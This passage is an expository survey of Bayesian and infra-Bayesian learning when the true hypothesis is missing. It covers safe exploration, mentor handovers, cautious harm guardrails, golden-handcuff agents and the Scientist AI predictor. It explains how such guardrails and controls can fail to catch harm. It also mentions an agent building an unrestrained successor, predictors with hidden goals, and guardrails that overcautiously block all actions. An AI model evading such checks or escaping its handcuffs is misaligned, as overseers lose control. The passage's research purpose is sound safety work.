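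$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E\mid H_j)+\tau\,x(E)}$$

But "something else" doesn't specify how likely two failures in ten cycles are, so x(E) is undefined. If it meant "the pump never fails", x(E) would be zero and the probability of the catch-all would drop from 10% to zero. If it meant a 20% failure rate, that probability would rise to 46%. If it meant that the pump was bound to fail in exactly those two cycles, x(E) would be one and the probability would rise to 99%. The evidence is the same in all three cases, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether the controller should now doubt its list.

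Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior. The controller can still calculate that the 5% rate is 18 times as probable as the 1% rate, because the catch-all cancels out of that comparison. But it can't calculate how probable either rate is, and it can't forecast the next cycle unless it assumes that its list is complete.

A designer could invent a value for x(E), for example by spreading the catch-all's probability evenly over all constant failure rates. After the same ten cycles, "something else" would have a probability of 20%. But it would then be an ordinary hypothesis about constant rates, and the list would again have no hypothesis for a pump that fails mainly in storms.

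The statistician George Barnard had raised the underlying objection by 1962, in a discussion with Leonard Savage excerpted in *G.A. Barnard* (2015). Probabilities add up to one only if we have counted every possibility, and Barnard said we can never list every hypothesis that might explain the data.

The catch-all is more useful as a store of prior probability for later hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease. The hypothesis that the disease causes a patient's symptoms was once part of the catch-all, and doctors can now split it off and give it a likelihood. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off". He worried that each new theory would have to start with a smaller prior than the one before, until new theories had little chance of success.

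### Adding hypotheses as people think of them

Wenmackers and Romeijn turned this idea into a set of rules called *open-minded Bayesianism*. Their main example is a food inspector who considers two hypotheses about a restaurant. If the kitchen takes the proper precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella, and otherwise the chance is 20%. She tests five dishes and all are positive. If she started with even odds, the odds are now 3.2 million to one that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that her test strips might be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

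An ordinary Bayesian can't add the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated. The open-minded inspector gives it a prior taken from the catch-all, say one in 1,000, and works out what she would now believe if it had been on her list from the beginning. The five results have a probability of one if the strips are contaminated and about one in 3,000 if the kitchen is careless, so the new hypothesis gets a probability of 86%. The odds between the two original hypotheses stay at 3.2 million to one, because the rule for adding a hypothesis preserves the ratios among the old ones.

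Wenmackers and Romeijn describe several versions. The *vocal* version keeps the symbols τ and x(E) in every calculation. The *silent* version leaves out the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on the current list, so the learner can give a new hypothesis any probability. The inspector followed the *hybrid* version, which is silent between additions but takes each new prior from a limited reserve.

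### How new hypotheses can crowd out the truth

If a fixed list of hypotheses includes the true one, a Bayesian's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. We want the same from an open-minded learner once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that this holds if the number of hypotheses added later has a finite limit. Without such a limit, none of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions of open-minded Bayesianism guarantees convergence.

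The silent version fails because nothing limits the probability of new hypotheses. If false ones keep arriving and each receives a substantial share of the probability, they can distort the forecasts forever. The hybrid version's failure is more surprising because its reserve limits the total prior of new hypotheses.

Suppose a coin is fair, and the learner gives this hypothesis a prior of 90% and reserves the other 10% for hypotheses not yet proposed. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes that the coin was certain to produce exactly the sequence just seen, and that the next toss has a 90% chance of heads. The learner gives this new hypothesis half of the reserve, a prior of 5%. The sequence has a probability of one under the new hypothesis and about one in a million under the fair-coin hypothesis, so the posterior odds favor the new hypothesis by about 58,000 to one. The learner's forecast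 for heads rises from 50% to almost 90%.

After that one toss, the new hypothesis might predict 50%, as the true hypothesis does. But a second new hypothesis can then be added that fits every past toss perfectly and has half the prior of the first, and a third after that. Each toss halves the likelihood of the older hypotheses, which makes up for the smaller priors. Sterkenburg and de Heide calculate that the number of tosses needed between one new hypothesis and the next grows by only about one each time. With a 10% reserve, the tenth new hypothesis can dominate the forecast 15 tosses after the ninth.

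The log-loss bound described earlier, which is only 0.1 nats for a prior of 90% on the truth, doesn't apply here because it covers forecasts that all come from one mixture. The new hypothesis is scored as if it had predicted the 20 tosses, but it wasn't on the list when the learner was forecasting them. A forecast of 90% for a fair coin adds 0.5 nats of loss on average, and this happens again each time the open-minded learner adds a new hypothesis.

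Sterkenburg and de Heide express this by multiplying the probabilities that the learner actually gave to each successive observation. In the coin example, this product can fall below any fixed fraction of the probability that the true hypothesis gives to the same record, even though that hypothesis is never removed from the list.

The same problem could affect software that prompts a language model for explanations and adds them to a list, like the systems described earlier that generate hypotheses and eliminate those the evidence contradicts. If the log is in the prompt, the model can easily write an explanation that fits it perfectly.

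### No credit for old evidence

Sterkenburg and de Heide propose repairing the hybrid rule with a *forward-looking* version. This version sets a new hypothesis's likelihood on the existing record equal to the probability that the learner's successive forecasts gave that record, regardless of how well the hypothesis fits it. The hypothesis therefore enters with a posterior equal to its prior and gains or loses probability only through its later predictions. The method comes from research on combining expert forecasts, where it lets an expert join late.

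In the coin example, the first newcomer would enter at about 5%, and its forecast of 90% heads would move the learner's forecast from 50% to only 52%. Later newcomers would share the rest of the reserve. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that once the true hypothesis is on the list, the learner's forecasts for the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The proof holds for any rule for generating new hypotheses from the record, as long as we fix the rule and each hypothesis's share before we apply the theorem. They conjecture that forecasts about the whole future also converge.

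The food inspector gets this guarantee only by no longer counting her five positive tests in favour of contaminated strips. That hypothesis starts with a probability of one in 1,000 and stays there until she tests more dishes. She would need five more positive results before it became more probable than not, yet Wenmackers and Romeijn designed their rules to explain why she can reasonably stop after the first five. The forward-looking rule doesn't distinguish a sensible explanation that somebody thought of late from one made to fit the record, so old evidence doesn't count in favour of either.

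An engineer who first thinks of a cracked seal after a pump has failed twice couldn't use those failures as evidence for it and would have to wait for new evidence. If the third failure floods the building, that delay could matter as much as a small prior.

Both versions also depend on someone else to propose hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide suggest that a learner would normally look for new ones only when its current list fits the data badly, but they leave open how testing for a bad fit would affect convergence. Looking more often may help the learner replace a bad list sooner, but it also lets in more false hypotheses.

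### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. An example is "in each cycle, the chance of failure is between 10% and 30%". The chance can change within that range from one cycle to the next, in any way and for any reason. In the basic version, the set is *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

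Such a hypothesis can be true without being complete. A pump that fails in 20% of cycles satisfies it, and so does one that fails in 12% of cycles on weekdays and 28% at weekends. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities can give a fairly good description of its movements and the objects it handles, but the people around it are harder to predict and may react to the robot's past actions. Its designer can use exact probabilities for the objects and wide ranges for the people.

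The learner doesn't average over the distributions in a set, because it has no probabilities for them. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight. Instead, it chooses the action a whose expected reward r is highest in the worst case:

$$\max_a\ \min_{P\in M(a)}\ \mathbb{E}_P[r]$$

where M(a) is the set of distributions that hypothesis M allows if the learner takes action a.

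*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two levers that each pay 1 or nothing. The chance of a payment is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and both can change at every step. The learner compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, so it always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an expected payment of at least 0.4 per step. A Bayesian would first have to choose a prior over the possible chances. An even prior would also favour the second lever, but a prior concentrated on 0.7 for the first lever and 0.4 for the second would favour the first.

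Savage proposed a different rule for such cases, *minimax regret*, which makes the largest possible regret (the shortfall from the best choice) as small as it can. In this example, the learner should pull the second lever 62.5% of the time:

| Plan | Lowest possible average reward | Largest possible regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first lever | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Second lever 62.5% of the time (minimax regret) | 0.36 | 0.19 |
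| Always the second lever (best worst case) | 0.40 | 0.30 |

An agent that uses minimax regret gives up some guaranteed reward to avoid missing a much better option. Minimax regret also gives the agent a reason to explore. Suppose the agent knows only that each of two levers gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1. Every plan then has a worst case of zero, so the worst-case rule ranks them all equally. Minimax regret favours trying both levers, because a plan that ignores one might miss a reward of 1 at every step.

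### Updating a set of distributions

The obvious way to learn with a set of distributions is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately, but this can make a learner abandon a good plan needlessly. Suppose a technician knows that a pump's fault is in the motor with probability one third, and otherwise in the seal or the bearing, but she doesn't know how likely each of those two is. Her van always carries a bearing, and she has room for either a motor or a seal. If she packs the seal, she can fix the pump with probability exactly two thirds. If she packs the motor, her worst-case probability of fixing it is one third, so she packs the seal.

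Before she leaves, she learns that the bearing is fine. If she updates each distribution separately, the probability that the motor is at fault is at least one third, while the probability for the seal could be as low as zero. She therefore swaps the seal for the motor. She would do this whenever the bearing is fine, and when it isn't, her choice makes no difference. She has in effect followed the plan with a worst case of one third, although the plan she started with had a better worst case.

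Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by remembering the value of the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. Each distribution μ carries a weight λ and an offset b, and after an observation L the update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

where L is one on the outcomes that are still possible and zero on the others, and g is the total reward. The last term adds the reward that the learner would have expected in the cases that didn't happen. In the technician's case, distributions with little chance of a faulty seal have a large chance of a faulty bearing, which she could have fixed. When she counts those cases, the seal is still worth two thirds and the motor one third, so she keeps the seal. If every set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

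### Guarantees without the exact truth

An infra-Bayesian learner can have many sets on its list and learn which of them hold. Appel and Kosoy measure its success by comparing its total reward over T steps with the best worst-case reward under a true hypothesis M:

$$\text{regret}=T\,\max_a\min_{P\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_P[r]\;-\;\text{expected total reward}$$

A hypothesis counts as true if the world always stays within its ranges, so several can be true at once. Suppose the two-lever agent also considers the hypothesis that the first lever gives a reward between 0.6 and 0.7. If that is true, an agent with low regret must eventually earn at least about 0.6 per step, because that is the best guarantee available. It can therefore learn to stop pulling the second lever, which it would never do with the wider ranges alone.

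Appel and Kosoy characterise the lists of hypotheses for which some learner's regret over T steps grows no faster than T raised to a fixed power below one. For two important classes of problems, they give learners whose regret grows roughly as the square root of T, so taking a hundred times as many steps cuts the average regret per step by about a factor of ten. The world's behaviour may depend on everything the learner has done, as long as it stays within the ranges. This requirement is much weaker than having a grain of truth about a world that contains other agents.

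Another approach, *agnostic learning*, assumes nothing about the world and guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy on a given list. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), such guarantees are hard to obtain outside supervised learning, where a learner predicts labels from examples, and are often impossible when the list of strategies is infinite.

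Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example of a world that reacts to the learner. Omega, a very good predictor, picks one of two yes-or-no questions, and a gambler may bet on the answer. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so a Bayesian who thinks Omega's choice has nothing to do with his bets expects to gain five cents and accepts. But Omega picks a question the gambler will get wrong whenever there is one. The gambler wins only if he would have been right about both, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian who allows for any way Omega might pick the question refuses, because every bet loses money on average in the worst case.

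A Bayesian could also avoid these losses by giving some prior probability to the simple hypothesis that his bets lose three times in four. The example therefore shows the harm done by a missing hypothesis, but not that only an infra-Bayesian can avoid it.

### The costs of caution and computation

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. The agents chose between two levers that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, but in risky worlds the better lever could also cause a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000. In one test, 99% of worlds were risky. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a prior of only 1% had a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no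 catastrophes, while a Bayesian agent with the correct prior had one in 1.5% of runs. However, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

The experiment shows both the benefit and the drawback of caution, but it doesn't test what happens when a hypothesis is missing. The misspecified Bayesian gave risky worlds a small prior probability, and the infra-Bayesian agent had the right description of them from the start. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, and that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

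The rule is more cautious when the sets are wider. With the earlier costs of £1,000 per failure and £100 per cycle for a backup, a controller that allows failure rates from 1% to 30% will run the backup, because the worst expected loss without it is £300 per cycle. That is the right choice if the pump fails in 20% of cycles, but if the true rate is 1%, the controller spends £100 per cycle to save an average of £10. It would pay almost £1,000 per cycle for a backup if it allowed every rate up to 100%. With a range of only 1% to 5%, it would leave the backup off, as the original Bayesian controller did. Using sets makes the grain of truth condition easier to meet, but at least one set on the list must still contain the truth.

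Permanent traps are a further difficulty because, in Appel and Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis gives each action the same range of rewards at every step. If pulling lever B could end all reward forever, the range for lever A would also have to include zero, since A yields zero after the trap. The best worst-case reward is then zero, and a guarantee of low regret against zero gives no protection. An agent in such a world needs some other safeguard, such as a mentor to whom it can hand over control.

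Computation is the other main objection. Appel and Kosoy's learners aren't designed to run efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak found a learner that is, for problems in which actions and outcomes are points in a ball and each hypothesis consists of linear equations between the action and the average outcome. Wherever the equations leave the outcome open, an adversary can choose it. The learner keeps a region that represents the average outcomes it has seen and looks for an action with a good worst case. It enlarges the region when repeated plays produce an average too far outside it. Each enlargement adds substantially to the region's volume, so the learner needs only a few. It also never has to learn about behaviour that the world doesn't show.

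This learner's regret also grows roughly as the square root of T, but small changes to the problem make it intractable. Even finding the best worst-case action under a known hypothesis becomes NP-hard if the outcomes lie in a simplex (a higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, or if the actions lie in a general shape with flat faces. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely to exist. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where choosing an action under a known hypothesis is easy but learning which hypothesis holds is hard.

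### What the designer has to supply

A catch-all hypothesis only requires the designer to choose how much probability to reserve, but it helps the controller little until somebody replaces it with a definite hypothesis. Open-minded Bayesianism also needs a source of new hypotheses, a rule for when to consult that source, and a decision about whether old evidence should count toward them. Somebody still has to think of the cracked seal in time, even if the designer didn't foresee it.

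An infra-Bayesian controller could run the backup pump correctly even if nobody had thought of cracked seals, provided its designer had allowed for failure rates up to 30%. The designer has to choose such ranges before seeing the data, and they must be wide enough to include the truth but narrow enough that planning for the worst case is useful. An engineer who is sure that no pump in service could fail in 20% of cycles would probably choose too narrow a range, for the same reason he would have left the 20% rate off a list of hypotheses.

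## Exploring safely when the dangerous hypothesis has little weight

Suppose the waterworks has a single pump, and its first failure floods the building beyond repair. The pump still fails in 20% of cycles, so the flood comes at cycle 5 on average, and within ten cycles with probability 0.89. A controller that initially gives the 20% rate a probability of one in a billion needs about 148 cycles to correct its belief.

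The evidence before the flood is also misleading, because it consists entirely of successful cycles, which favour lower failure rates. If the controller splits the rest of its prior evenly between 1% and 5%, four successful cycles cut the probability of the 20% rate to less than half of one in a billion. A failure at cycle 5 then raises it to about three in a billion, but by then the controller no longer has a pump to run. Before each cycle up to the flood, the controller estimates the chance of failure at 3% or less. A *guardrail* is a check that blocks an action when its estimated probability of harm is too high, and one with a limit of 10% would allow all of these cycles.

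### Trying everything

Exploring more was the remedy for the lever agent that always pulled A, but it can destroy an agent when some failures are permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove this for *asymptotically optimal* agents, which are certain to end up doing as well as possible from the position they have reached in every computable environment.

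Their main lemma is that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything over and over. Suppose an agent has run the pump dry 99 times and never does so again. Some other computable world matches the real one exactly until the hundredth dry run, which brings the highest possible reward for ever. The agent has the same history in both worlds, so it also stops at 99 in the second one and never follows the best policy there. To be asymptotically optimal in both, it must run the pump dry a hundredth time, and by the same argument a hundred-and-first. This works for any computable plan of fixed length that starts from a recognisable, recurring situation. The proof assumes that nothing the agent can do in the real world brings near-maximal reward for ever, since an agent already receiving such reward could stop exploring.

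If each attempt at some plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. At 20% per attempt, it is about 1% after 20 attempts. This completes the proof that, with probability one, the agent either destroys itself or loses every recurring opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction would also have lost many ordinary abilities. A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time, including the Thompson sampler.

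The theorem gives no time by which the disaster must happen, and few engineers need a system that would succeed in every computable world. But it shows that eventual optimality is a poor goal for an agent that can come to permanent harm. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

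A Bayesian agent may also leave such questions unsettled, as in Orseau's good enough effect, but it can still take risks before it stops exploring. In an example from the paper, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 gives no reward until some unknown step and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 0.5 to the possibility that action 1 never gives a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.59, versus 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores early. After a failed attempt at step 100, trying again is no longer worth the lost reward.

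Stopping is reasonable here, but it comes after the first attempt at action 1, when the agent gave no probability to that action being fatal. If it had been fatal, the agent would have died on that attempt while correctly maximising its expected reward. Even an agent with no curiosity can therefore fall into a trap that its prior leaves out.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy. The more Mentee expects to learn from a period under the mentor's control, the more likely it is to hand over. They prove that in the limit Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it outperformed both a weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. But between handovers, Mentee maximises expected reward under its own posterior, so it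 is still exposed to dangers that the posterior gives little weight.

### A guardrail that trusts the most cautious hypothesis

Suppose an agent has several theories of the world and one is correct, but it doesn't know which. If it acts only when an action is safe enough under the most pessimistic theory, it never underestimates the danger. It may also never act, so it needs a rule for ignoring theories that have become too implausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out such a rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

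The rule depends on how far the posterior probability of the true hypothesis can fall by bad luck. They show that one divided by this posterior never rises on average. Ville's inequality, which earlier limited an auditor's lucky winnings, then gives

$$P\big(\text{the posterior of the truth ever falls below }\delta w\big)\le\delta$$

where w is the prior of the true hypothesis and δ is a risk that the designer chooses. If w is one third and δ is 0.05, the posterior of the truth has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 1/60. The observations don't have to be independent, so the bound still holds when an agent's own actions determine what it sees. Bengio and colleagues also construct a case that comes as close to the bound as we like, so no general argument can improve it.

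The guardrail then ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability. It keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α is below δw, the true hypothesis stays in this set at every step with a probability of at least 1 − δ. As long as it does,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{truth})\ \le\ \max_{h\,\in\,\text{set}}P(\text{harm}\mid h)$$

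The guardrail blocks an action if the right-hand side is above its limit.

Suppose the controller starts with a third of its prior on each of three failure rates, 1%, 5% and 20%, and engineers first run the pump on a test bench where failures do no damage. With δ at 0.05, an α of 0.016 is small enough. After the ten lucky cycles described earlier, the controller's forecast of 3.8% would satisfy an ordinary guardrail with a limit of 10%. The cautious guardrail keeps the pump off because the 20% rate, with a posterior of 7%, is still in its set. Removing that rate would take 18 successful cycles in a row from the start, and a pump that fails 20% of the time produces such a run only 1.8% of the time.

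Without the test bench, the guardrail would block the first cycle. It would then get no new evidence, so it would keep blocking even if the pump really failed in only 1% of cycles. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest letting a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

### What a tiny prior does to the guardrail

If the 20% rate has a prior of one in a billion and δ is still 0.05, α must be under five in 100 billion. With a cut-off that low, the set includes almost any hypothesis that fits the data. When the leading hypothesis has a posterior of one half, for example, the set could contain up to about 14 billion members. Under a universal prior, it would include hypotheses that fit as well as the leading one but take about 34 bits more to describe. Among so many hypotheses, at least one will usually predict disaster from whatever the agent proposes, so the guardrail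 would block nearly everything.

The designer also has to know roughly how small w is before she can choose α, although she doesn't know which hypothesis is true. If she trusts her prior and sets α at 1%, a hypothesis with a prior of one in a billion is outside the set before the first cycle. The guardrail then estimates the chance of failure at no more than 5% and lets the pump run. Its output doesn't show that the theorem's condition has failed.

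If the true hypothesis has a prior of zero, no α works, because α would have to be both positive and below zero. Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds depend on a non-zero prior for the truth. Convergence to the closest hypothesis, as in Berk's theorem, doesn't restore the harm bound. If a controller considers only failure rates of 1% and 5%, even its most cautious hypothesis gives a 5% chance of failure for a pump that fails 20% of the time.

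Bengio and colleagues hope that later work can derive bounds from partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, but they don't develop the idea. Such bounds might not need a prior that includes a complete and correct model of the world. Infra-Bayesianism also aims to avoid that requirement.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a game played on a machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten known features, each 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to its reward. The reward also includes random noise. If the reward on any step exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent favours levers with high expected rewards, which makes an explosion more likely. A game lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every lever.

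They ran 10,000 games for each of several guardrails and limits. An ordinary guardrail, which averages over the posterior, prevented all explosions when its limit was strict but allowed many when the limit was looser. The cautious guardrail's results depended heavily on α. When α was near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. When α was near 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At values in between, it performed much like the ordinary guardrail, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

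Even a guardrail given the hidden list allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% chance of harm per step. If every step carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%. When harm is permanent, a limit that seems strict for one action can therefore allow a very high risk over a sequence of actions.

At larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated the probability of harm more often than the theorem requires. But it usually underestimated that probability for actions with a true 50% chance of harm, so the reassuring overall rate came from the less dangerous actions.

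The agent's prior in this experiment gave equal weight to all 1,024 possible hidden lists, and the researchers drew the true list from the same distribution. Even with this well-matched prior, the theorem would require an α below 0.00005 when δ is 0.05. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is to balance safety and usefulness when the prior is good, but it doesn't test a guardrail whose prior disfavours the true hypothesis.

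### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead makes an agent cautious through its prior over rewards. The agent is a version of AIXI whose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new, but it believes it could lose a great deal.

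The agent normally takes the action with the highest expected reward. If the best value it expects falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. Suppose it gives probability p to receiving −L at every step from now on. Since it can't do better than 1 otherwise, its expected value is at most

$$(1-p)\times 1+p\times(-L)=1-(L+1)\,p$$

which is −1 or less when p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L at 999, the agent hands over once it sees a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster.

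The universal prior assigns that probability even to dangers that nobody has thought of. Suppose a program of K bits can recognise some new kind of action, such as running the pump with its inlet valve closed. A slightly longer program describes a world that behaves as it always has until the first such action and then gives a reward of −L for ever. No past observation counts against this program, because the action has never happened. The universal prior therefore includes a disaster hypothesis for every new kind of action that is simple to describe, whereas the dogmatic prior used the same construction to punish any departure from one chosen policy.

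Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K+C}$$

where C is a constant, the reward-maximising part of the agent will never be the first to take that kind of action. A mentor has to do it first. If K + C were 20 bits, an L of about a million would be enough.

This result matters when the true hypothesis is missing, because the proof doesn't use that hypothesis's prior weight. The agent can avoid an action that would crack a seal without having considered cracked seals, provided the action is new and easy to describe. The protection comes from the universal prior, which covers an enormous range of hypotheses, including ones in which a new action leads to disaster. A controller that considers only two failure rates has no such hypotheses, so adding a large L to its reward scale would not help.

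The theorem also protects much less against familiar actions. The agent avoids what its mentors have never done, but it doesn't correct risks they take routinely. L would have to be about 100,000 times larger to leave the first thousand occurrences of an action to the mentors than to leave them only the first. Even that would not save the building if the mentors ran the pump themselves, since they would probably flood it within ten cycles.

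### The price of a small prior in handovers

A poor prior makes this agent dependent on its mentors. If w is the prior of the true environment and γ the discount factor, Ebtekar and Cohen show that

$$\text{expected number of safety handovers}\ \le\ \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1w$$

where each handover lasts one step. With L at 1,000 and γ at 0.99, the bound is about 690,000 for a prior of one in a thousand and 2.1 million for a prior of one in a billion. Making the prior a million times smaller thus only triples the bound, just as it tripled the time a passive learner needed to reach even odds. With a prior of zero, the bound is infinite, although the safety theorem would still hold.

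The bound also grows in proportion to L. Each extra bit in the description of a dangerous action doubles the required L, and so doubles the bound on handovers. For the 20-bit example, even a prior of one in a thousand gives a bound of about 700 million steps. These are worst-case figures. The actual number of handovers could be far lower, but nobody has yet measured it.

The agent also hands over control at random to learn from its mentors. At step t, it starts a random handover with probability t^(−1/3), and the handover lasts ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps. The share of time under mentors' control goes to zero, but slowly. With γ at 0.99, random handovers would still take up about 70% of the agent's time around step one million, and about 4% around step one trillion. This exploration lets the agent come to match or exceed its best mentor at all but a vanishing share of steps.

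Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several limits of the design. Nobody can compute the agent exactly, and the known ways of making it computable are still very slow. The agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it won't produce a useful result that requires a kind of action no mentor can perform. The design also requires that the mentors never cause the disaster themselves, even when they take over in a situation that other policies have created. Experiments are still needed to find out whether some value of L gives acceptable safety and performance in real tasks. Finally, the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

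### A guarantee relative to the posterior

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a different danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals of its own. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, learns to approximate the exact Bayesian posterior P_n, the probability that a statement is true given a fixed set of data. Its training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log odds of a specified harm H by too much.

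They call a predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, still add too much risk. The measure of added risk is

$$\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid\text{answers released})-\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid\text{no answers})$$

with negative values counted as zero, where logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Both probabilities come from the posterior P_n. The true distribution, which they call P*, doesn't appear in this definition.

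Suppose the predictor advises on whether to run the pump. The chance of a flood is 1% if it gives no answer, and releasing its answer raises this to 3% according to the posterior but to 20% in reality. The added risk is then 1.1 according to the posterior and 3.2 in reality. If the limit is 2, the predictor counts as safe because it faithfully reported its posterior, even though that posterior is badly wrong.

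The posterior P_n follows entirely from the prior and the data, so more computing power can bring the predictor closer to it, but not closer to the truth if the data lack the necessary evidence. Bengio and colleagues chose P_n as the reference so that they could ask whether training produces a predictor that departs from the posterior in a harmful way, without first having to show that it is right. They say explicitly that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

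Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training losses, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that R_shell is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its example, a mental-health chatbot does severe harm only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. These numbers are only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

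This argument from coordination fails if the posterior gives almost no weight to the way in which the messages do harm, because the posterior may then understate the risk of all 10,000 at once. If it does, a predictor that copies the posterior perfectly will approve every message, even without a hidden goal.

Bengio and colleagues assume that the set of causal models includes a correct one and that every model in it has a positive prior. They defend the first assumption on the grounds that natural language, mathematics and computer code can express any known scientific theory. A prior of one in a billion satisfies these assumptions. The safety argument also assumes that using the exact posterior with the guardrail would add little enough risk over a whole deployment. The risks from many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable total, so a designer has to check this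 assumption for each kind of harm. Because P_n is again the measure of that risk, even a successful check would not reveal a danger that the posterior leaves out.

### Asking for help far from past experience

An agent can also decide when to ask for help without weighing hypotheses about the world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid the Bayesian approach because it requires a prior that contains the true world model, or something close to it, and a posterior that is practical to compute. Their agent instead decides based on how far its current situation is from those in which a mentor has already shown it what to do.

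At each step, the agent sees an input x, such as a set of sensor readings, and either acts or asks. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action for that input. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step after taking action y. The agent never observes this chance, so it can learn only from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call *local generalization*:

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))\big|\ \le\ k\,\|x-x'\|$$

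where π(x) is the mentor's action for input x and k is a constant. In other words, what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as what the mentor would do now. If k is 0.1 and the two inputs are 0.2 apart, copying the earlier action costs at most two percentage points of safety.

The assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. Both the rate of asking and the total extra probability of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, then go to zero as the time horizon grows. So the agent still needs a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, but the list covers how the mentor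 might behave instead of how the world might work.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn a reward. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without help. The paper's agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states. Both its average shortfall from the mentor and its rate of asking go to zero, even with infinitely many possible states and no resets.

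Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's shortfall by starting it and the mentor in the same state and comparing their total rewards. If the agent ruins itself at step 5, the reward it loses afterward therefore counts toward the shortfall. Asymptotic optimality does not count such past losses, and they consider the reward guarantee for Mentee similarly lenient.

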